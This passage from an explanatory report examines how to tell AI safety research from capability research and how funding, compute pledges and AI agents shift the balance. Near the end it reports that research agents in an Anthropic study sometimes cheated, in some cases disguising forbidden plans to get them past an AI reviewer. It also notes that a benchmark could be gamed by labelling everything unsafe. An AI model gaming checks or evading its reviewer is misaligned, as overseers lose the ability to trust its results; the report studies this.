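Correlation lowers the risk only if p, each group's chance of error, stays the same, and what makes groups agree may also make them all more optimistic. If enthusiasm for a new method raises p from 5% to 15%, the risk that at least one of five independent groups errs is 56%. Even if the groups always agree, the risk is 15%, up from 5%. The groups that can build a technology are also probably more optimistic than experts in general, because people who thought it dangerous may never have learned to build it.

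### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes just reluctant enough to act alone to cancel the bias toward acting. One way to do this is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. Sharing may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, the groups may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

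A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anybody. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value, so sensible bidders offer less than their estimate. A group about to go ahead alone should likewise ask what it would think of the project if everyone else able to do it had declined. Few decisions can be quantified this precisely, but in an example where values and errors both vary by about 1, a group should act only if its estimate of the value is above 0.54 with two groups, or above 1 with four.

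Finally, a group can keep its opinion but let others decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, reduces the risk to that of a single judge. A majority vote can reduce it much further. With five groups, independent errors and p at 5%, a majority wrongly approves the project about 0.1% of the time, compared with a 23% chance that at least one group wrongly goes ahead when each acts alone. If the groups always reach the same verdict, a vote leaves the risk at 5%. Where no vote is possible, a group can choose to go ahead only if it believes most of the others would approve.

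It is unclear who should vote. A vote limited to those who could carry out the project leaves out most of the people the project would affect, and a country that plans to go ahead whatever the result arguably shouldn't take part. The curse can also work in reverse. If every party has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the most pessimistic one can block an agreement that would benefit them all.

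The main objection to the principle is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that a 2013 draft of Bostrom and colleagues' paper discussed Galileo's defiance of the Church, which the published version leaves out. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse, and that scientists now feel much less pressure. The objection seems stronger for publishing an unpopular theory, which other scientists can refute, than for releasing a dangerous open-weight model, which nobody can take back.

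All these remedies assume that the groups want what is best for everyone. A company that expects to profit from going ahead, or fears losing a race, has much less reason to defer.

### Testing "if we do not, others will"

Developers can defend almost any project by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. This is a good argument only if another group is able and willing to do the work soon enough that the delay would be worth little.

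These conditions often hold for a method that follows from published work and costs little to try. They also hold fairly well between the largest developers, which have similar resources and release similar models within weeks of each other. They hold less well when few groups have the necessary compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and modern language models and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. A company that can copy a reasoning model within months might have taken much longer to invent one.

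The argument is also weaker when the work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. A rival may know roughly how a model works and still have to find out which details matter. Even if it knew every detail on release day, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version.

A short delay may still be useful. AISI advises defenders on the assumption that they can use a few months to strengthen their systems. The expectation that others will do the same work is therefore a weaker reason to go ahead when they are likely to take longer.

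The claim that others will do it anyway can also become true because groups accept it. Suppose five groups are able to do something harmful. If one holds back and each of the other four would go ahead with probability q, independently, its restraint prevents the harm with probability (1 − q)^4. That is 81% when q is 5%, so the claim is probably false, but only 6% when q is 50%. Each group that accepts the claim becomes more likely to go ahead, which raises q for the rest. If all five accept it and go ahead, no single group's restraint would have changed anything, even though all five together could have prevented the harm.

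A developer may build a system because it expects a less careful rival to build it first otherwise. That can be a good reason if the developer really is more careful. But any developer can believe this about itself, and if five do, all five will build. A developer that doubts whether stopping alone would matter can still offer to stop if the others do.

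## Why safety and capability research are hard to tell apart

Anyone who wants safety research to grow faster than capability research has to decide which projects belong to each. A foundation has to choose among applications, and a government that limits capability research but exempts safety work has to define the exemption. People can sort projects by topic, by the researchers' aims or by the effects of the work, but each method misclassifies some projects.

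A paper's topic is the easiest thing to check. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts papers by the main topic of their titles and abstracts. Under its rules, a method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content counts as safety research, but work that protects a system from traditional cybersecurity threats does not. So a defence against thieves copying a dangerous model might not count, although it could prevent a lot of harm.

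Topic labels can also count capability research as safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists self-supervised learning among the methods in safety papers. In self-supervised learning, a model learns from raw data by predicting parts that are hidden from it. This can make models more robust, but as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* points out, it can also make them more accurate and reduce the amount of data they need. Developers also use it to give language models most of their general ability.

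Researchers' aims are hard to check, and researchers have reasons to misstate them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how ordinary capability work gets labelled as safety research. People tend to assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. Even researchers who sincerely aim at safety may advance capability more. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into chatbots.

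### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually start with a language model that has learnt to continue text, and train it further on example answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers A is

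1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

so if A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model, step by step, so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as.

Safety researchers took up RLHF because nobody can write down everything people want from an AI system, but people can often recognise a good answer. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need many of the same ingredients. He also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about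 it.

The same training made models much easier to sell. A model that only continues text may respond to a question with more questions, whereas one trained with RLHF usually answers it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as their example of a capability externality, a gain in what AI systems can do as a side effect of safety research.

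Critics think this side effect outweighed the benefit. One of them, commenting on Christiano's post, credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that the product had drawn about $10 billion into AI. That would be 2% to 5% of the critic's estimate of total AI investment in 2023 ($200 billion to $500 billion), but the critic thought this money would speed up progress several times more than other AI investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was easy to use, that people hadn't noticed how good models had become, and that training on good sample dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

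The evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed is weak. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained its successor with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano saw a real but modest improvement in the successor. A commenter who had tried the older model found ChatGPT far better at conversation. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

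Christiano also argues that other researchers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of the early work. If others would have developed it two years later, the early work gave companies a useful product two years sooner and safety researchers two more years to study its failures. His defence therefore holds only if the extra study helped safety more than the earlier product harmed it. He thinks it probably did, partly because holding back a useful technique would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later. But he doesn't think RLHF research automatically counts as safety research, and wants researchers to show that each project addresses an important failure.

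### The relative-improvement test

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) proposes judging research by its effect on the balance between safety and general capability. Researchers would measure how much a method improves a safety score, such as resistance to attacks, and how much it changes general capability, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. A method would pass if it improved safety more than the usual course of progress would have.

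Suppose a new training method raises a model's safety score by 10 points and its capability score by 5. If models that are 5 points more capable usually score 8 points higher on safety, only 2 of the 10 points exceed what the capability gain would predict. A method that adds 4 points of safety and nothing to capability does better by this measure, although its total safety gain is smaller.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, which warns operators when a system receives input unlike its training data. Image-recognition models generally get better at it as they become more accurate. But some methods pass the test because they improve detection without raising accuracy much.

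They also answer the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems, arguing that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied now and that other people will build more capable models anyway. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that slower development gives researchers more time with models at each level of capability. They could both be right, since Christiano's view concerns which models are worth studying and the paper's concerns how fast they should arrive. His expectation is therefore a better argument for giving safety researchers access to the strongest models than for building those models sooner.

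The test measures how a method changes a model's scores, but not how much money the improved model attracts. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from insulting children may leave its scores unchanged and still let the developer sell it to thousands of schools. If the critics of RLHF are right, much of the harm from RLHF came from this kind of commercial effect, which no capability benchmark would detect.

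### What safety benchmarks measure

The test also needs safety scores that measure something other than capability. To find out whether common safety benchmarks do, Ren and colleagues first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They applied principal component analysis to the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

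They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if they are reversed. Two capability benchmarks correlate at about 68% on average, so a "safety" benchmark with a similar correlation to capability adds little new information. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. In the results selected below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

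| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Helpfulness in conversation | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 78% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) that people wrote | HarmBench | −31% |
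| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". WMDP scores, by contrast, had a strongly negative correlation with capability, because more capable models know more that could help somebody build a weapon. Scaling up alone makes the WMDP score worse, so a developer that improves it has probably done something specific about the danger.

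Small differences in measurement can change whether work looks like safety or capability research. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, can be split into a calibration error and a second term, p × (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20% correlation.

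These correlations are better evidence about benchmarks than about research. They compare different models, whereas a safety researcher usually tests one model with and without a new method, and a gain in that test can be real even on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers stop following such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, Google DeepMind took questions that a bias benchmark included only for comparison and reported its score on them as a safety result. But Ren and colleagues' data don't fully support their dismissal of research on overseeing very capable systems. Researchers in that field use GPQA because its questions are too hard for most people to check, and its high correlation with capability doesn't rule out learning something about oversight from it.

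### What later studies change

More recent work supports the warning but makes single correlations look less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. Models' scores on R-Judge's main measure had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test. For another measure, how often models recognised harmless records, the correlation was 0.16, but it had been 0.85 when they had tested only their first nine models.

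R-Judge's main measure, F1, also rewards a model that doesn't distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. If a fraction u of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2u / (1 + u). In R-Judge, u is 52.7%, so this model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues could score. A developer could therefore pass the relative-improvement test on this measure by making its model label every record unsafe.

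Researchers also disagree about whether safety is one property or several. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight benchmarks on 134 models and finds that three separate abilities describe the results much better than one. One is strictness in refusing requests, which raises scores on some benchmarks but lowers them on another that penalises models for refusing too much. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that capability benchmarks with the same label tend to rank models alike, while safety benchmarks with the same label often don't. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) examines 37 behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and finds a general factor behind them. If there are several kinds of safety, whoever applies the relative-improvement test has to decide how much weight to give each, and can't determine that from the data.

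A safety score also doesn't measure how much harm a model will do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. It suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of requests in a self-harm category and 95% in a hateful content category. Because the hateful requests were nearly three times as common, the model would answer about six times as many of them as self-harm requests.

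*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a better way to check a safety benchmark than correlating its scores with capability across existing models. The method changes a model's personality traits while its capability stays the same. If the safety score changes, the benchmark probably measures something besides capability. This avoids comparing models that differ in many other ways, although a score that changes could still be a poor measure of safety.

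### How research areas compare

Verification research probably contributes less to capabilities than work in the other main areas. Bucknall and colleagues note that a method for confirming how much compute a company used to train a model does nothing to improve the model. They make an exception for some mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, which could reveal properties its developers didn't know about.

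Evaluations measure a model without changing it, so their direct effect on capabilities is small. But to find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to learn how to get the best performance out of it, and developers can reuse what they learn. A good benchmark can also lead developers to compete for the highest score. A test of whether models can find software vulnerabilities is useful both to people who want safer software and to people who want a better hacking tool.

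Whether robustness research counts as safety or capability research depends on the kind of robustness. Some researchers argue that all of it is capability research, since self-driving cars would be far more widespread if they were more robust. Others argue that robustness is separate from capability, just as resistance to poison doesn't make a person cleverer. Ren and colleagues found evidence for both views. Scores on fixed sets of tricky text or images mostly rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks and to attacks tailored to a particular model did not. Work on jailbreaks is therefore probably a better use of a safety budget, though it may still make models easier to sell.

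Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify as safety or capability research. Ren and colleagues left it out because it had no well-established benchmarks. Finding out why a model deceives its users would mainly help safety, but the tools used to do so could also help engineers find out why it makes mistakes in arithmetic. How much capability research gains from interpretability is largely a matter of opinion, and the answer could change if the tools become good enough to guide training.

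Of all safety research, work on oversight methods probably has the largest side effect on capabilities, because a better way to judge difficult answers is also a better way to train a model to give them. Ren and colleagues say that "scalable oversight", the usual name for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, increasingly means methods that improve a model's mathematics. Supporters reply that people will need such methods because they won't be able to check the most capable systems unaided. Christiano accepts that this work will keep making models more useful but tentatively thinks it is worthwhile. The two sides mostly disagree about whether companies would solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. That seems likely for mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to expose, and less likely for work whose flaws customers can't see.

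### How much precision each decision needs

A funder can tolerate rough categories. Suppose an assessor correctly classifies 95% of safety projects and 95% of capability projects, and half of 1,000 applicants for safety grants do safety research. The funder would approve 475 safety projects and 25 capability projects, so only 5% of the grants would go to capability research. It can reduce the damage by preferring areas with small externalities and by asking applicants for oversight or robustness grants how their earlier work contributed to capability.

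A reviewer judging one paper needs more detail, but only about that paper. They can ask for safety and capability scores for the same model with and without the new method, and for evidence that the safety gain exceeds what a more capable model would have achieved anyway. One favourable benchmark shouldn't be enough, because Wang and colleagues' results depended heavily on the measure and the set of models. The reviewer still can't tell whether the method will attract investment, which may matter more than either score.

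The same 95% accuracy would be far too low for a treaty that limited capability research and exempted safety research. If 2% of 10,000 projects were safety research, roughly the share that ETO found among published articles, the assessor would exempt 190 safety projects and 490 capability projects. About 72% of the exempt projects would be capability research, even before anyone relabelled a project to qualify. Governments that fear strengthening a rival would have good reason to dispute such exemptions. A treaty will generally work better if it limits something inspectors can measure, such as training compute, than if it relies on a project's purpose. However, a compute limit would also stop some safety research on the largest models.

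## Using money, computing power and AI labour to change the balance

A funder can pay for safety research without a perfect definition of it, but raising its share is hard because the rest of AI research grows too. If safety makes up 2% of research, 2 projects in every 100 concern safety and 98 don't. To make safety 10% of the total while the other 98 stay as they are, the world needs x safety projects, where

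x / (x + 98) = 0.10

If 2 of every 100 AI research projects are on safety, raising that share to 10% by adding safety projects would take about 5.4 times today's safety output, assuming the other 98 projects stay constant. If the other 98 double in the meantime, safety output has to double just to stay at 2%, and reaching 10% takes 10.9 times today's output. Switching 8 of the original 98 projects to safety would also bring the share to 10%, with no new projects, but other AI research would shrink by about 8%.

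### What a grant changes

A safety grant can bring new people into AI, move people from other AI work, or pay for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI researchers work on safety and a funder pays for 30 safety posts. Ten go to people who would have done safety research anyway, ten to people from other AI work and ten to people from outside AI. The number of safety researchers rises from 20 to 40 and the total from 1,000 to 1,010, which increases safety's share from 2% to about 4%. A funder that counted all 30 people as new to AI would put the share at 4.9%.

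Even if employers replace the ten people who switched, the share is still 3.9%. While safety research is this small, nearly all the change in its share comes from adding people to it rather than from having fewer people elsewhere.

A safety grant for work that would have happened anyway can still be useful if the university spends the money it saves on more safety posts. But if the university spends it on capability research, the safety grant has in effect paid for that research. The funder can't observe what would have happened without the grant, but it can compare the people it funded with similar applicants it turned down.

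### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on moving researchers to new topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond to targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but in the programmes he studied, it set aside about $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invited applications.

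Myers paired scientists with calls for applications, producing about 20.2 million pairs, and recorded whether the scientist applied, which happened in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. An algorithm scored how similar each call was to the scientist's earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. He then estimated how much the money and the similarity each raised the chance of applying. If one unit of similarity has the same effect as four units of money, a call that is one unit less similar must offer four more units of money for the scientist to be equally likely to apply.

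The model also has to account for competition, because larger sums attract more rivals, and ignoring this would understate the effect of money. In one of Myers's checks, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70% once he included the number of rivals each scientist expected. Even then, a typical difference in similarity (one standard deviation) mattered about four times as much as a typical difference in money.

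His main result is that changing a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds. The abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as an extra $1 million a year, which implies that a grant of about $330,000 a year would have to grow to $1.33 million.

Even a small change in research direction can require much more funding. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The scientist would need about four times the expected funding to choose a trial of a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV over a closer project, a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys. Myers estimates that a scientist would want to expect roughly $4 million before making a 30% change, far more than the NIH's common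 grants provide.

Myers also checked whether the grants changed what scientists did. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning a grant differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their work was closer to the call's objectives, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, because the 2020 paper finds that they attract more productive scientists.

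These figures may not apply to AI. A biomedical laboratory often has individual pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher can switch from making a model more accurate to making it harder to jailbreak with much the same software and hardware. The NIH also used targeted calls to fill gaps that scientists had neglected, so part of the apparent cost of switching may reflect how unattractive the topics were. On the other hand, AI companies pay much more than universities, which makes anyone who could work for them more expensive to recruit.

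Two of his findings probably do apply. Scientists respond far more to calls close to their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A safety funder will therefore get more for its money by describing problems that people can work on with tools they already have, or by paying students who haven't yet specialised. If the effect of a grant fades within five years, a single round of funding won't change the balance for long.

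### The Alignment Project and two other programmes

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the largest international attempt to draw outsiders into the field. It funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other funders include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

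OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas from outside the leading laboratories. Rival companies are in effect paying into a common fund for a public good, although the amounts are tiny compared with their own research budgets.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice. About 7.5% of applicants received a grant, and the average grant was about £450,000. The institute also offers computing power and access to its researchers.

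Several of the 60 projects let people apply their existing skills to AI, an approach that Myers's results support. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour, are applying that theory to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make them easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also received a grant, but it already worked on safe AI, so the grant is more likely to have paid for work that would have happened in some form anyway.

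It is too early to judge the results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), one of the early outputs, credits both the Alignment Project and the foundation Coefficient Giving, so it cannot be attributed to either funder alone. A better test, in a few years, would compare the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out, much as Myers compared winners and losers.

The programme's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that the project is closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The institute is well funded. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, against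 $10 million for its American counterpart, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports plans for another £120 million. But much of the institute's work is testing models, so more funding won't necessarily mean more grants.

The United States funds a smaller and broader programme through the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), a group of four universities with a $20 million federal award. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the five projects in its latest round. One examines why people react differently to the same AI failure, and another designs a course on responsible AI for public health workers. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic accidents would probably not count either as safety research.

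Coefficient Giving has made a much larger grant to one organisation, Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money should put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the frontier developers. About a third of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs.

| Programme | Money | Recipients | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
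| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million, about $36 million | 60 projects in 8 countries | £50,000 to £1 million |
| TRAILS, fourth seed round (US) | $515,000 | 5 projects | $40,000 to $160,000 |
| Grant to Resolution (philanthropic) | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions | 1 organisation | Up to $160 million |

A single large grant can pay for experiments and salaries that sixty small ones can't, but sixty grants spread the risk that one group has the wrong idea. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more compute and for competitive salaries to attract the best people. Higher pay helps if it attracts people from capability research or from outside AI. If it only moves the same few hundred specialists between safety organisations, it mostly raises the cost of employing them.

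### Promised shares of budgets and compute

A frontier developer can change its own balance faster than any outside funder can, by reassigning staff and compute it already has. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimates that 6% of its research compute goes to safety. If that is typical, a developer would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is loose, because a budget also covers salaries and "ethical use" may include work that Anthropic didn't count.

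OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it pledged to give a new Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%.

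The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be 0.7% of what it has in three years. OpenAI published no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not easily show that it was falling behind.

Any pledge has to define what counts as safety. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If this applied to all its work, monitoring would take up about 17% of its total compute (20 of every 120 units). Monitoring may make the company's own systems safer, but it isn't research that others can use. A company that promised 15% of its compute "for safety" could therefore keep the promise through monitoring alone, without funding any new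 experiments.

Current proposals are meant to be more specific, but none binds a company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit now to giving safety 25% of their compute once models reach a set score on Epoch AI's capability index. A company may find it easier to promise compute it doesn't yet have to give up. The 25% figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes on safety. This is a weak guide, since engineers already know how to build most of a reactor's safety systems.

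Where a company gets its compute for safety research affects when new capabilities arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if the company takes compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes compute from capability research, they arrive later and safety researchers have more time to prepare, but the world also spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models.

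Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if finishing the most powerful systems would greatly improve the services customers get. Otherwise, it makes sense to take some from capability research too. In his main example, taking compute from customers early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research improved on this by less than one percentage point.

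The 75% and 25% are assumptions, and the size of the reduction depends on how quickly safety researchers learn, which nobody knows. The model is more useful for deciding when to make a pledge. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. A pledge that covers research on oversight, where such side effects are probably largest, is therefore riskier than one that covers verification.

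### AI systems as research labour

Compute increasingly buys research labour as well as experiments, because AI agents can now do some of the work. In a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix known faults in other models. They chose ten:

- **In conversation:** agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, stating something the model knows is false, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty.
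- **Under attack or with sensitive data:** giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and revealing private information.
- **In how it treats people and pursues goals:** social bias, seeking power, and exploiting a flawed measure of success.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly made it worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

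The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The program multiplied the benchmark scores and took a root (the geometric mean), so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The best method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better than the originals on almost every fault. This is fairly good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass the tests.

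Chen and colleagues also asked 28 AI safety researchers for ideas. These researchers had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, had each published on at least one of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, not counting the chips, whereas eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate.

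The comparison favours the agents, because they could try an idea, see its score and try again, while each person submitted an idea and never saw its score. The AI result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

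Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help, which suggests that they didn't need an expert to give them a direction. But they tended to follow the dominant literature. On the fault of agreeing with mistaken users, 98% of their methods were of one type. More AI labour may therefore produce many more attempts without many more ideas. Sharing results seemed to help. When the five agents could no longer read each other's findings, their score on that fault fell from 23% to 17%, though this was a single run.

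Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most cases were fairly harmless, with an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the researchers warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might hide its cheating better.

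Another experiment was closer to how a company would use AI labour. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, the trained model scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. However, the early version had already received some safety-related training, and the audit measured only the faults Sonnet was trying to fix.

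The larger limitation is that all of these faults are easy to measure. Researchers don't have good benchmarks for faults that are rare or appear only in more capable models. An automated researcher could make mistakes that nobody notices on problems where people can't reliably judge the answer. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last through lengthy further training on other tasks.

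The same labour speeds up capability research, since only the benchmarks in this set-up are specific to safety. A company that replaced them with programming tests would have an automated capability researcher. Capability work may even gain more, because its progress is easier to measure and some safety experiments are slow. Chen and colleagues point out that some serious safety failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment on them takes much longer than 30 minutes.

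If AI labour tripled the output of safety research and made all other research six times as productive, safety would go from 2 projects in 100 to 6 in 594, and its share would halve to 1%. If both grew equally, the share would stay at 2%. To raise it to 10% through automation alone, AI labour would have to speed up safety research 5.4 times as much as other research.

The outcome therefore depends on who gets the AI labour. EconoTimes reports that in the week when safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research used about 12%. The two can overlap, so the figures don't show how much of the AI labour went to safety. A promise about compute would now also partly determine who gets that labour. Outside funders can buy AI labour too. At the rates in Anthropic's study, $150,000 buys 1,000 hours of a researcher's time or 37,500 hours of an agent's, although someone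 still has to pay for the experiments and check the results.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

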